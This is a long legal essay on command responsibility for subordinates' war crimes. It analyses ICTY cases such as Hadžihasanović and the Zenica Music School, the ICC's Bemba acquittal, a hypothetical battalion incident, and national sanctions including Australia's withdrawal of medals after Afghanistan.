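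A superior with limited power to punish can still be liable for failing to use it. Clément Kayishema, a prefect in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, argued that he could only have locked up the killers of Tutsi refugees for 30 days. The judges at the Rwanda tribunal agreed that this punishment would have been derisory, but they convicted him, noting that he took no action against the killers in the three months before he left the country.

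Read literally, "all feasible measures" in article 86 might demand more than "necessary and reasonable" ones, because a commander who replaces violent guards could also have moved the prisoners. The Halilović judges cited article 86 to explain their own test and did not treat it as stricter. This seems right, since a commander who has solved the problem one way should not be guilty for failing to solve it another way as well. The ICC's appeals judges also rejected a demand for every conceivable measure when they acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2018.

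### Before any warning

At this stage, the commander's job is to make breaches less likely. The list of "general measures" in the 2006 judgment comes largely from the 1987 Commentary. Commanders should maintain discipline, instruct their troops, and remind them before an engagement which acts to avoid, taking into account the situation and the troops' morale.

Hadžihasanović commanded the 3rd Corps of the Bosnian government's army, which fought Bosnian Serb and Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia, from November 1992 to the end of October 1993. He repeatedly reminded his units of the Geneva Conventions and prohibited them, under threat of punishment, from detaining civilians or mistreating prisoners. He also asked some brigades to investigate whether they were holding people unlawfully and to report back. The judges accepted that he had tried to set up a system to prevent and punish crimes.

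His subordinates passed the orders on. The 7th Brigade's command told its units to respect the Conventions and to report anyone who mistreated prisoners, while its own military police were beating prisoners in the middle of Zenica. Such orders are easy to issue and to present as evidence at a trial. The tribunal that tried Japanese leaders in Tokyo after the Second World War had said that a commander does not fulfil his duty by issuing "routine" orders.

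Following the 2005 trial judgment in Halilović, the trial judges distinguished these general measures from "specific measures" against a crime the commander knows about. In their view, a commander is guilty if he neglects the specific measures, but not necessarily if he neglects only the general ones.

The prosecutors in Halilović's case appealed against the distinction, and in 2007 the appeals judges rejected the distinction as artificial, calling it a "confusing and unhelpful dichotomy". They said the only standard is whether the superior failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the person who committed it. They added that how this standard applies depends on the circumstances, and that whether particular measures were sufficient is a question of evidence, not of substantive law. The appeals judges repeated this in 2008 in the case of Naser Orić,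 who had commanded Bosnian government forces in Srebrenica.

The ruling closed off a possible defence, though it did not make poor training a crime in itself. Under the old distinction, an officer who had been warned of a massacre could have argued that the omissions charged against him, such as not giving clear orders or not supervising, were merely "general". A court can now simply ask whether he did enough in view of the warning.

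Because sufficiency is treated as a matter of evidence, no court can give officers a list of measures that will always protect them, and two panels of judges could reach different conclusions on similar facts without either making a legal mistake. But a fixed list would probably be worse, because a sergeant would find it impossible to complete and a general would find it far too easy.

Halilović's acquittal stood despite the ruling because, according to the ICTY, the prosecutors had not proved that the offending troops were his subordinates.

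### On a warning

Once a commander has reason to believe that particular subordinates are about to commit a crime, his measures must be directed at that crime. The 2006 judgment requires them to be "specific and closely linked to the acts they are intended to prevent". The judges in Strugar had listed five failures that post-war courts held against commanders: not obtaining reports on whether operations were lawful, not issuing orders to bring a practice into line with the law, not protesting against criminal action, not disciplining the troops, and not insisting that a higher authority act immediately.

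The duty to report matters for officers with little power of their own. A captain who cannot arrest a neighbouring unit's interrogators can still tell the brigade commander that they are about to torture someone, and keep telling him until he acts.

In Strugar's own case, an order closely linked to the crime would have been an express prohibition on shelling the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The trial judges thought he should have issued one before Yugoslav forces attacked a hill above the city in December 1991, with artillery in support. Those forces had already shelled the Old Town that October and November, both times ignoring general orders to respect protected buildings.

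The trial judges in Orić's case said in 2006 that the more serious or imminent the crime, the faster the superior has to react. They convicted Orić of failing to prevent the killing and ill-treatment of Serb prisoners in Srebrenica, and sentenced him to two years. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2008 because the trial judges had not properly established that a subordinate of his was guilty, or that he knew about the subordinate's crime. The trial judges' point about speed is still sensible, and it fits the rule that judges assess measures in the circumstances of each case.

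### The Zenica Music School

The 3rd Corps' official detention site was the prison in Zenica. From January 1993, however, soldiers of the 7th Brigade, mostly military police, took some of their captives to a music school a few hundred metres from the corps' former headquarters. Over the following months they held more than a hundred Croats and Serbs there, both soldiers and civilians. At night the guards led prisoners one by one between two rows of men who beat them with shovel handles, and played loud music to cover the screams. When European observers visited, a prisoner they were looking for was in the attic.

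The trial judges found that by 8 May 1993 Hadžihasanović had reason to know about the beatings. That spring, he received warnings from European monitors, the Croat command, a military judge and a senior officer at his own headquarters. He therefore had a duty to stop the violence, prevent more of it and punish the guards.

His lawyers replied that he had acted. His headquarters had asked Nesib Talić, the 7th Brigade's security officer, to report on the school. Talić answered that the brigade held people there for no more than three days, to gather information, and did not mistreat them. Two senior officers from the corps testified that they had also visited the school and seen no detainees. The judges found this very surprising, because former prisoners' accounts showed that the basement consistently held about ten to thirty people at the time.

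The corps had in effect asked the suspected brigade to investigate itself. The judges held that Hadžihasanović could not rely on Talić's answer when several outside sources contradicted it. The corps removed Talić from his post in December, more than six months after the warnings. It never sent a criminal complaint about the school to the military court, and the authorities did not prosecute Jasmin Isić, who had interrogated prisoners there, until 2001.

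One episode suggests that stopping the beatings would have taken little effort. In late May the civilian police asked Hadžihasanović about a prisoner named Anto Visković, whose wife had reported him missing, and the brigade released him. The brigade's military police commander then came to the cell and told the remaining prisoners not to worry. He punished a guard who came back to beat them, posted men at the door to keep other soldiers out, and returned some stolen property. These measures took a few hours and three guards, and conditions improved temporarily. The judges could not establish whether the corps had told him to take them.

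Hadžihasanović appealed against his conviction, arguing that he had heard only rumours, that the brigade had hidden the prisoners from him, and that his general orders and his character showed he would not neglect his duty as a commander. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Enver Hadžihasanović, Amir Kubura* (2008), the appeals judges rejected all these arguments. The concealment hardly mattered, because people outside the brigade had told him what was happening.

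Kubura, who was in charge of the 7th Brigade from 12 April 1993, was closer to the guards but was acquitted over the school because the prosecutors could not prove that he knew of the crimes there. Security officers reported directly to the corps, so the inquiry to Talić might not have passed through Kubura.

### While a breach is going on

The ICTY's judges treated the duty to suppress a breach as part of the duty to prevent, because stopping a beating prevents further blows. A commander therefore fails to prevent a crime if he learns of it while it is happening and lets it continue. Strugar learned of the shelling during the attack, and the judges convicted him partly because he did not make sure that it stopped.

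Stopping a breach usually requires an order followed by a check. A radio call to a guard post may be enough if someone the commander trusts goes there to see what is happening. If that is not enough, the commander can send the military police, relieve the guards or move the prisoners elsewhere.

Soldiers sometimes have to threaten their own side to stop a breach. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between American soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to open fire on the soldiers if they tried to kill the villagers. The soldiers held back. Article 87 would not have required this of Thompson, because he had no command over them, but a commander there would have had more authority and a clearer duty. The other main part of Hadžihasanović's trial centred on whether a general must be ready to fight one of his own units.

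### The hostages at Orašac

Several hundred foreign Muslims had come to central Bosnia to fight, and some local men joined them. On 13 August 1993, the Bosnian army made one group of them, the El Mujahedin detachment, part of its 3rd Corps. In April and June of that year, men from the group's camp had killed four Croat villagers at Miletići and 24 Croat prisoners near Maline.

In October a Croat ambush killed several of the detachment's men, and the Croats captured another who was wounded. On 15 October the detachment abducted five civilians in the town of Travnik, to exchange for the prisoner and the bodies. Mehmed Alagić, who commanded the corps' forces in that area, had forbidden such abductions. His command threatened to attack, and the detachment released two of the hostages. On 19 October it abducted five more.

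Hadžihasanović knew of the second abduction by 20 October. His deputy told Alagić to resolve the matter, and Alagić ordered the detachment to release the hostages. The next day, members of the detachment took one hostage, Dragan Popović, to a pit in a meadow and beheaded him in front of the others, as the ICTY's *Summary of the Judgement for Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura* (2006) describes. Alagić did not meet the detachment's commander until 29 October, when he again threatened to use force, but the army never did.

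The trial judges concluded that as of 20 October a reasonable commander would have had to use force at once. Orders had failed twice, and the detachment had taken more hostages after the first threat, so another threat was unlikely to work. Hadžihasanović knew what these men had done at Miletići and Maline, and he had not trained them in the law of war. On paper he had the means to use force, since Alagić had more than 6,000 troops and artillery, and witnesses estimated that the detachment's main camp held 100 to 150 men.

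A defence witness, a local officer, said the army was already fighting the Serbs and the Croats and did not want a third front. The judges answered that the aim would have been to free a few civilians, not to disarm the whole detachment. That answer may be too simple, because an attempt to free the hostages might still have led to wider fighting with the detachment.

Time was also short, because Popović died a day after Hadžihasanović learned of the abduction. The judges thought that an ultimatum, with guns visibly trained on the camp, might have worked within hours, and a later incident gave this view some support. A few days later the detachment seized a drunken Bosnian soldier. His brigade commander aimed artillery at the camp and threatened to attack it, and the detachment soon released the man and apologised. The judges cautioned that little could be concluded from this incident, since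 much more was at stake with the Croat and Serb hostages.

They also argued that, even if there was no time to attack, Hadžihasanović had put himself in this position by using in battle a unit he knew to be violent and untrained, and that he did not have to accept the unit on those terms.

The appeals judges reversed the conviction in 2008 because they found that Hadžihasanović did not have effective control over the detachment. They saw the supposed need to attack it as evidence of this, since a unit's members are hardly a commander's subordinates if he can make them obey only by fighting them.

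This is persuasive as criminal law, and it means force is hard to include among the measures required of a commander, because the more force he needs, the weaker the case that he was in command. A duty to use force is still realistic where all but a few of the troops obey, for example when a colonel has military police disarm a mutinous guard platoon. The trial judges' fallback argument no longer supports a conviction, but it still has some value as advice. An army should establish whether a unit will obey before sending it into battle, because it may not be able to enforce obedience later.

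### Afterwards

After a crime, the commander must make sure that someone investigates it and that the people responsible face punishment, but he need not punish them himself. The judges in an earlier ICTY case said that he must take an important step in the disciplinary process. The 1987 Commentary suggests that, depending on his powers, he can inform his superior, draw up a report, propose a punishment to someone who can impose it, impose one himself, or send the case to the judicial authorities with whatever evidence he has found.

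The 3rd Corps referred killings to a court at least once, after soldiers of the 7th Brigade executed six captured Croat soldiers and a Serb civilian at Dusina. It reported the killings to the duty judge of the military court in Zenica, who opened an investigation. The trial judges held that this met Hadžihasanović's duty to punish.

The question in the Bugojno case was whether a lesser step was enough. On 5 August 1993 two soldiers of the 307th Brigade beat six prisoners in a furniture shop the army was using for detention, and one of them, Mladen Havranek, died. Hadžihasanović learned of this from an inspection report of 18 August, which said the soldiers were in custody and proceedings had begun. According to one of the inspectors, he expressed satisfaction.

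The trial judges decided that the proceedings had only been disciplinary, with a maximum penalty of 60 days' detention, which they considered too little for a killing. They convicted Hadžihasanović of failing to punish the two men. They also convicted him of failing to prevent later beatings in Bugojno, because the mild punishment had encouraged other guards.

The appeals judges agreed that 60 days would not have been enough, but they reversed both convictions. A civilian police report of 20 August showed that the municipal prosecutor had attended a meeting with European observers where they discussed Havranek's murder. The trial judges had not considered that the prosecutor might have known of the case because the brigade had filed a criminal report with him. A military prosecutor would have been the more suitable recipient, but Hadžihasanović was not to blame if the municipal prosecutor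 failed to pass the case on.

This was a generous reading, since the police report did not mention any complaint by the brigade, and a surviving prisoner did not testify in criminal proceedings against the two men until 2004. However, the prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that nobody had reported the crime, and they failed because a document suggested that someone had.

The trial judges had accepted disciplinary punishment for looting, and the prosecutors asked the appeals judges to rule that it could never be enough. The appeals judges declined, saying that it might be enough in some circumstances. The test is probably how the heaviest penalty the commander can impose compares with the crime. Two weeks' detention may be enough for stealing a watch. For a death or a serious injury, the commander has to refer the case, and he can confine the suspects in the meantime. The appeals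 judges said that immediate and visible measures were needed at Bugojno as well.

Only one of Hadžihasanović's convictions, for the Music School, survived appeal. The trial judges had sentenced him to five years, and Kubura to two and a half for failing to prevent or punish looting. Prosecutors had asked for 20 years and ten, according to RFE/RL's *Tribunal Convicts Two Bosnian Muslim Generals* (2006). The appeals judges reduced the sentences to three and a half years and two years, according to Detektor's *ICTY Bugojno Crimes Verdict Revised* (2008).

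### Why punishing later is not enough

A commander who knew that his men were about to kill prisoners, and let them, cannot avoid liability by court-martialling them the next day. Preventing and punishing are separate obligations that arise at different times, and the time for preventing ends when the crime is complete. Article 86(2) refers to measures "to prevent or repress" a breach, which could be read as offering a choice, but the judges in Strugar rejected that reading.

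If punishing subordinates afterwards excused a commander's failure to prevent a crime, a colonel who wanted revenge on a village could allow a massacre and then punish two privates as scapegoats. Later punishment still matters because it can prevent the next crime, and neglecting it would be a second failure. Punishing those responsible may also reasonably earn the commander a lighter sentence.

The duty to punish applies even when the commander could not have prevented the crime. A commander who learns of a murder a week later is not at fault for the death but still has to act. The judges therefore do not require proof that a superior's inaction caused the crime, since a failure to punish can hardly cause something that has already happened.

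Failing to punish can, however, lead to further crimes. In March 1945 guards shot four Allied prisoners at a German airfield under the command of Major Karl Rauer. He received a report that they had been trying to escape and did not order an investigation. Two days later his men shot seven or eight more and gave the same explanation, and the day after that they shot a wounded prisoner. A British court acquitted Rauer over the first killings and convicted him over the others.

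The 2006 trial judges drew a rule from such cases. A superior who knows of a crime and does not punish it has reason to know that it may recur, at least among the same group of subordinates. The appeals judges accepted this only in part. They reasoned that soldiers will probably take a commander's failure to punish as acceptance, if not encouragement, so that failure is relevant to whether he was on notice of further crimes. But it does not automatically prove that he was, and judges must also consider what else he knew. The appeals judges' approach is more careful, though it would make little difference to someone in Rauer's position by the second day.

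### From 06:00 to 18:00

The judgments describe these decisions years later, with the documents in order, but an officer has to make them in a few hours with little information. Suppose a lieutenant colonel commands a battalion of 600 soldiers in a war between two states that have joined the Protocol. At 06:00 a medic radios that guards from one company beat three captured enemy soldiers during the night. One of the three has trouble breathing.

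At 06:00 she can either ask the company's captain to look into it or give orders herself. The captain is there and knows his soldiers, and he will be annoyed if she bypasses him. But he has not reported the beating, so he either does not know what his guards do at night or does not want her to know. She orders all questioning to stop, sends the prisoners to the medic, and tells the captain to confirm within ten minutes that this has been done. She also asks a lieutenant from another company to drive over and check.

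At 07:00, nobody has yet named the guards responsible. The commander can wait for names, which avoids removing innocent soldiers, or take the whole platoon off guard duty. Replacing thirty soldiers leaves a gap elsewhere, but it protects the prisoners now and makes it harder for the guards to agree on a story with witnesses. She swaps the platoon with one from the reserve.

It is 08:00, and the military police can arrive by 14:00. Bruises change and somebody may clean the room before then, so the commander has the medic photograph and record the injuries, locks the room, and collects the guard roster and the radio log. Nobody questions the suspects, because amateur questioning can spoil a criminal case. She does not give the inquiry to the captain, for the same reason that Talić was the wrong person to ask about the Music School.

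At 09:00 she sends brigade a four-line report marked as unconfirmed, although her staff would rather wait until the facts are clear. The report may turn out to be wrong and will not make the battalion look good. But brigade can check whether other battalions have the same problem, and her superiors cannot help with a case they have not heard about.

**10:00.** A truck is due to take the prisoners to a camp in the rear. They would be safer there and nearer a surgeon, but if they stay, the police can interview them as soon as the police arrive. The man with the breathing trouble leaves by ambulance at once. The other two can wait until the police have spoken to them, provided they agree, the medic allows it, and they are no longer near the company that beat them.

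**12:00.** She sends her deputy to inspect the two other companies holding prisoners. There is no report of trouble there, and one beating does not prove that there are others, as the judges accepted in the case of Bugojno. A surprise inspection may also look like an accusation, but it takes little effort. She also tells all her company commanders, without saying who is guilty, that the police are investigating a beating and that anyone who touches a prisoner will lose his post the same day.

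**15:00.** The captain has four names and proposes two weeks' confinement for each. That would be quick and visible to the whole battalion, and she would get the men back soon. But the surgeon has now reported three broken ribs and a damaged lung. Deliberately causing such injuries to a prisoner of war is a grave breach, and two weeks is far too light a punishment. In some armies, a summary punishment can also prevent a later trial for the same act. She hands the case to the police and keeps the four men away from prisoners and witnesses.

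**18:00.** The radio log shows that a private told the company's duty officer about the beating at 02:10, and that the duty officer woke the captain. Nobody did anything until the medic called. She puts the captain's deputy in charge of the company for now and adds the captain's name to the report. She could leave him in post until the investigation ends, since he may have an explanation and changing a company commander during a war is disruptive, but he appears to have known of the beating for almost four hours, and his soldiers know that he knew.

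## Judging afterwards whether a commander did enough

The lieutenant colonel's report names a captain whose duty officer woke him soon after 02:10 with news of a beating, and who did nothing until the medic called at 06:00. Someone now has to judge him, whether a court, a service board or a general with the power to reprimand. A court needs stronger proof than a general does, but they should all ask the same questions, in this order:

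1. Did he have a duty to act, and power over the people who did wrong?
2. What information did he have, and when did he get it?
3. What could he have done at that moment?
4. What did he do?
5. How serious was the shortfall?
6. Which sanction fits it?

The captain commanded the guards, so he had a duty to stop the beating and report it, and the power to do both. If the guards had come from another unit, the judge would have to ask whether they would have obeyed him.

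The judge has to establish what the captain knew before asking what he should have done. If the duty officer mentioned only some shouting, a call to the guard post was a reasonable start. If the duty officer said that guards were beating prisoners, the captain should have got up and gone there himself.

The judge should then list the steps the captain might have taken at 02:10, such as going to the room, sending his deputy, calling the medic or waking the lieutenant colonel, and cross out any he had no means to take. The broken ribs should not influence this list, because the captain did not know about them and an injury makes every precaution look obvious afterwards. The injury, the length of the delay and the captain's state of mind all matter when the judge weighs how serious the failure was. His state of mind probably counts most in choosing between a reprimand and a trial.

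Article 86(2) applies only when a subordinate has committed a breach, is committing one or is about to. If the captain had taught his soldiers nothing and they had behaved well by luck, he would have neglected his duties under article 87 without committing a crime under the Protocol, and only his own army could discipline him. In a criminal trial, article 87 is mainly useful for describing what a competent commander does.

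### Article 28 of the ICC's statute

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Article 28 of its founding treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute, sets out when the court can convict a superior for subordinates' crimes.

| Point | Article 86(2) of the Protocol | Article 28(a) of the ICC's statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Any superior | Military commanders and people effectively acting as such |
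| For what | Any breach by a subordinate | Crimes that the ICC can try |
| Information | Knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Measures | All feasible measures within his power | All necessary and reasonable measures within his power |
| Link to the crime | None stated | The crime occurred "as a result of" his failure to exercise control properly |
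| Sanction | Penal or disciplinary | Up to 30 years in prison, or life in extreme cases |

A separate paragraph covers civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

The words "should have known" in article 28 of the Rome Statute could allow the ICC to convict an officer who heard nothing alarming because he never asked. Under the ICTY's Čelebići ruling, he would not be liable. It is unclear how broadly the words apply, because the ICC has convicted only one person as a commander, the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, and his trial judges found that he actually knew of the crimes. International Justice Monitor (2018) reported that the appeals judges heard argument on whether they could apply "should have known" instead. They acquitted him on other grounds.

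Two of the judges who acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, thought that switching the case against him from "knew" to "should have known" would have been unfair. Their joint opinion, published with the judgment (International Criminal Court, 2018), compares a commander who should have known to a doctor who sees symptoms but has not yet made a diagnosis. Such a commander is at fault for not monitoring his troops, so prosecutors must prove which signs he had and what he did about them. A commander who knew must defend the steps he took against the crime itself. Boards outside the courts should also make this distinction when they blame an officer for "failing to act", and specify whether he ignored a crime or failed to notice one.

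### Whether the failure must have contributed to the crime

The ICTY's judges did not ask whether a superior's inaction caused the crime. The words "as a result of" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute make that question hard to avoid. If the guards stopped beating the prisoners at 02:00, the captain's silence caused none of the injuries. An ICTY judge could still ask whether he had failed to punish the guards. An ICC judge who took the words literally would have to acquit him, unless the guards beat somebody later because he had done nothing about the first beating.

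On appeal in Bemba's case, the prosecutors proposed a way around this. They read the phrase as merely explaining why the commander is responsible, with no need to prove that his failure led to the crimes. Monageng and Hofmański (2018), the two judges who wanted to uphold the conviction, rejected this reading in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*. They reasoned that the English text strongly suggests a causal link and that nobody should answer for a crime to which he has no connection. They also pointed out that the ICTY's statute has no such phrase. For failures to punish, they agreed with the judges who had confirmed the charges that the causal link is to later crimes, which the earlier impunity encouraged.

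Judges have disagreed about how strong the link must be:

- The judges who confirmed the charges asked only whether the commander's failure had increased the risk of the crimes.
- The trial judges held that it would clearly be enough if the crimes would not have happened under proper control, but added that the law required less. They did not define how much less.
- One of the trial judges, Kuniko Ozaki, asked whether the crimes were reasonably foreseeable.
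- Sylvia Steiner (2016), another trial judge, asked whether there was a high probability that proper control would have prevented them, and Monageng and Hofmański adopted her test.

Steiner's test seems the most workable. A stricter test would let a commander escape responsibility by suggesting some unlikely way the soldiers might have committed the crime anyway. The increased-risk test would cover almost any lapse in discipline.

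Her use of the Protocol is less convincing. She relied on article 86(1), which covers breaches that "result from a failure to act", but that paragraph concerns breaches committed by omission, such as starving a prisoner. Article 86(2), on superiors, has no such wording.

The majority that acquitted Bemba did not settle whether a commander's failure must have caused the subordinate's crime. In a concurring opinion published six days after the judgment, Chile Eboe-Osuji, one of the majority, bases article 28 on endangerment, the danger that a commander creates by leaving armed troops without proper control (International Criminal Court, 2018). Jackson (2022), in *Causation and the legal character of command responsibility after Bemba*, considers causation together with the older dispute over whether a superior takes part in the subordinate's crime or commits a wrong of his own. The two questions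 are connected, because if the wrong is the commander's own omission, he can be guilty of it even if it made no difference to the crime.

### Bemba's troops and what he did about them

In October 2002 Ange-Félix Patassé, president of the Central African Republic, asked Bemba for help against a rebellion by his former army chief, François Bozizé. Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a rebel movement that held much of northern Congo, and sent about 1,500 of its soldiers across the border. They stayed until March 2003. They murdered and raped civilians and looted their homes, first in and around the capital, Bangui, and later in other towns.

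Bemba mostly stayed at his headquarters in Congo but kept a good deal of power over the troops. The trial judges found that he controlled the MLC's money, could open inquiries and set up courts martial, and gave the order to withdraw. He began to respond within days of the first reports of crimes and took at least eight steps in four months.

| Step | Outcome, as the trial judges saw it |
|---|---|
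| Inquiry under Colonel Mondonga, from the first days | Did not question suspects about murder, follow up reports of rape or examine the role of commanders |
| Visit to the Central African Republic, early November | Met Patassé and the UN representative, General Cissé |
| Speech to the troops near Bangui, November | No lasting measure followed from it |
| Court martial in Congo, December | Tried seven soldiers, all for looting minor items and small sums |
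| Commission at Zongo, a Congolese border town, late December | Looked only at looting, had only MLC officials as members and apparently interviewed no soldiers |
| Letter to Cissé, January | Cissé offered to take part in an investigation |
| Letter to the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), February | The FIDH's president doubted that the court martial had been impartial |
| Mission to the town of Sibut, late February | Reporters interviewed a narrow group of people while armed MLC soldiers moved among them |

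On 21 March 2016 the trial judges convicted Bemba of murder and rape, as war crimes and crimes against humanity, and of pillaging. They called his response grossly inadequate and found that he had mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They said he could have trained and supervised the troops properly, investigated in earnest, given clear orders, kept soldiers away from civilians, dismissed offenders, and shared information with the local authorities. He could also have withdrawn the troops, an idea he had first considered in November. In June they sentenced him to 18 years. According to a defence brief published by the International Criminal Court (2016), prosecutors had asked for at least 25 years, which his lawyers argued was far outside the usual range for superiors.

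### The acquittal

On 8 June 2018 the appeals judges reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. The majority judgment (International Criminal Court, 2018) first narrowed the case. Prosecutors had added many of the individual crimes after judges confirmed the charges, without amending the charges, and the majority held that Bemba could not be convicted of those crimes. That left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging.

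The majority then held that a commander need not use "every single conceivable measure within his or her arsenal". He may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a measure, including its effect on military operations, and may choose the least disruptive one if he can reasonably expect it to work. Judges must guard against hindsight, and comparing a list of crimes with a list of steps the commander might have taken does not by itself prove that he did too little. They must identify specifically what a reasonably diligent commander would have done in his place. The accused does not have to prove that he did enough.

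The majority found seven errors in the trial judgment, and these are the most useful to anyone who has to judge a commander:

- The trial judges gave too little weight to the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country from a distance. A witness had said that inquiries needed local members to help with language and contacts.
- They ignored Bemba's claim, which the prosecutors had not disputed, that he wrote to the country's prime minister asking for an international inquiry.
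- They let his motives colour their view of every measure. A commander must genuinely try to prevent or punish crimes, but he can do so and want to protect his troops' reputation as well.
- They blamed him for weaknesses in inquiries that other people had carried out. The majority would do so only if the weaknesses were serious, he knew of them, and he had both the means and the authority to correct them.
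- They faulted him for not empowering other MLC officials to investigate, without citing evidence.
- They never estimated how many crimes the troops had committed, so nobody could tell whether his response was proportionate.
- They relied on his failure to redeploy the troops, though nobody had told him before the trial that this was part of the accusation. He said he would have argued that moving troops could expose them to fire from their own side.

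Belgian police had arrested Bemba in 2008, and he had spent ten years in custody. The acquittal did not affect a separate conviction for interfering with witnesses in his trial. In 2023 he became Congo's defence minister.

### The dissent and the critics

Monageng and Hofmański objected first to how the majority had reviewed the facts. Appeals judges at the ICC had previously asked whether a reasonable trial court could have reached the finding, but the majority was ready to overturn any finding that could reasonably be called into doubt. The dissenters argued that almost no conviction would then survive if one of the three trial judges had disagreed, although the statute allows convictions by majority. The trial judges had heard 77 witnesses over almost four years, while the majority relied on a handful of items. One was the letter to the prime minister, which the witness who mentioned it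 had never seen.

The dissenters also disputed the majority's treatment of the measures. In their view, the list of steps available to Bemba was not hypothetical, because it followed from detailed findings on his control over his troops. Inquiries with members from both countries showed that he could overcome the practical difficulties. The majority complained that the trial judges had not determined what he should have done or how many crimes there were, but did neither itself. According to the dissenters, the evidence included between 500 and 815 reported victims of murder and rape. They thought judges should compare his response with the scale of the crimes he knew about, rather than with the few that prosecutors had listed individually.

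Their best point is that it did not matter who had caused the inquiries to fall short. If the results are poor and the commander can do more, he has not done his duty until he does it.

The majority was largely right to warn against hindsight. Commanders need to know in advance what judges expect of them, and a court could convict anyone if it only had to name one more measure he might have taken. Even the dissenters conceded that these warnings might not be wrong. The acquittal is hardest to defend on rape, which made up most of the remaining crimes. None of the inquiries pursued it. The Mondonga inquiry, in the first weeks, left out reports of rape, and the Zongo commission, nearly two months later, looked only at looting. Even without hindsight, a commander who hears reports of rape should know to have them investigated. If the majority had examined this point, it would probably have found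 its test for blaming the accused met, because he received the Mondonga case file and had the authority to send it back.

Lawyers have criticised the Bemba appeal judgment mostly for its effect on later cases. Mbokani (2018), in *The Bemba Appeals Judgment*, discussed the loosely framed charges and the changed standard of review. Sadat (2019), in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, found that the separate opinions had left considerable confusion about the court's law. An expert in ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argued that the ruling appeared to lighten a commander's burden and weakened the basis of the doctrine of command responsibility.

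Van den Wyngaert and Morrison would have required even less of generals. They placed the main duty on the platoon or section commander, who can watch the soldiers, and thought senior officers were entitled in principle to rely on those below them. In their view, a senior officer must check that the commanders immediately under him are controlling their troops, and replace or support any who are not. This is a sensible description of a working army but a risky rule of liability, because in a failing army each officer can blame the one below. Only two judges signed the opinion, so it does not bind later courts.

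### Offences short of command responsibility

After such an acquittal, a state may want a lesser charge for an officer who was careless but did not share in the crime. International courts have no such charge, so they must either convict a superior of murder through command responsibility or acquit him.

Some national laws fill the gap.

| Rule | Fault | Must a subordinate have committed a crime? | Heaviest penalty |
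|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: neglect of supervision | Deliberate or negligent failure to supervise, where the commander could have seen the crime coming and prevented it | Yes | Five years in prison if deliberate, three if negligent |
| Germany: failure to report | Not reporting a subordinate's crime to the investigating authorities at once | Yes | Five years |
| United States: dereliction of duty | Neglecting a duty that the officer knew of or should have known of | No | Three months for neglect and six if wilful; 18 months and two years if death or serious injury results |
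| Australia: administrative action | No offence needed | No | Dismissal, loss of rank or loss of honours |

Germany's two offences are in its 2002 Code of Crimes against International Law. The code punishes a commander who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime as severely as the subordinate, and makes careless supervision a separate and much less serious offence. Japan's delegate asked for roughly this separation in 1976. It lets a German court tell the public accurately what an officer did wrong. German courts appear not to have convicted anyone of either offence, so it is unclear how well they work.

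American military law has no general rule of command responsibility for American officers. Congress included one, with a "should have known" standard, in the law for the military commissions that try foreign detainees. Prosecutors mostly charge American officers with dereliction of duty, which covers nearly everything in article 87 where regulations impose the same duties.

The record of holding commanders responsible for Abu Ghraib and Haditha is mixed. Colonel Thomas Pappas, who commanded the military intelligence brigade at Abu Ghraib, received a reprimand and an $8,000 fine in 2005. One of his two derelictions was failing to make sure that his subordinates were properly informed, trained and supervised in interrogation, almost exactly the fault described in article 87(2). After Haditha, the Navy secretary censured a major general and two colonels, and prosecutors charged the battalion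 commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Chessani, with dereliction for not investigating the killings. A military judge dismissed the case in 2008 because a colonel who had investigated the killings had sat in on legal meetings with the general who brought the charges. Chessani retired at the same rank. The only marine convicted over the killings themselves was the squad leader, Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich, who pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction and did not go to prison.

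Commanders can also be punished administratively, as in the earlier case of My Lai. A court martial acquitted the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, of charges over his investigation of the massacre. The Army dropped criminal charges against the division's commander, Major General Samuel Koster, but reduced him to brigadier general and withdrew his Distinguished Service Medal.

### The Australian medals

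Australia took medals from officers after a 2020 inquiry into its special forces in Afghanistan, although the inquiry referred no one for failing as a senior commander. Paul Brereton, the judge who led it, recommended that the federal police investigate 19 people. The inquiry found that the crimes began and stayed hidden at the level of the patrol commander, a sergeant or corporal, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, stressed when the report came out. According to a 2023 briefing by the Australian Department of Defence, officers above that level had not known of the crimes or been recklessly indifferent to them, and had not failed to take reasonable steps to discover them.

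O'Sullivan (2024) compared this finding with the rule that commanders are liable if they knew or should have known. Part of the difference comes from Australia's criminal code, which adopted article 28 but replaced "should have known" with recklessness, so an officer who was only careless commits no crime under Australian law. If correct, the inquiry's finding on reasonable steps would probably have protected the officers even under the ICC's wording. The finding is open to some doubt, because soldiers were planting weapons and radios on the dead, and officers who relied on the patrols' own reports had little chance of noticing.

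Brereton nevertheless held that the officers who led the troops, squadrons and task groups bore "moral command responsibility" for what their soldiers had done, as BBC's *Australia strips officers' medals for war crimes culture* reported. He thought they could not in good conscience keep medals for distinguished service. In September 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, removed awards from a small number of them. AAP's *Commanders stripped of medals after war crimes inquiry* noted that Brereton's recommendation did not cover the position once held by Angus Campbell, who had commanded Australian forces in the Middle East and led the whole defence force until July 2024. Campbell had earlier offered to return his own Distinguished Service Cross, and The Australia Institute (2025) reports that the defence minister at the time declined.

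Martin Hamilton-Smith, who heads an association of SAS veterans, protested that the officers were being punished for acts they had neither seen nor known about. Marles agreed that they had not known, but said this was not the issue. In ABC News' *Australia strips medals from military commanders over Afghanistan war crime allegations*, he said that commanders receive credit for what their units do and should accept responsibility for the units' failings too. He asked whether anyone would have awarded the medals if the facts had been known.

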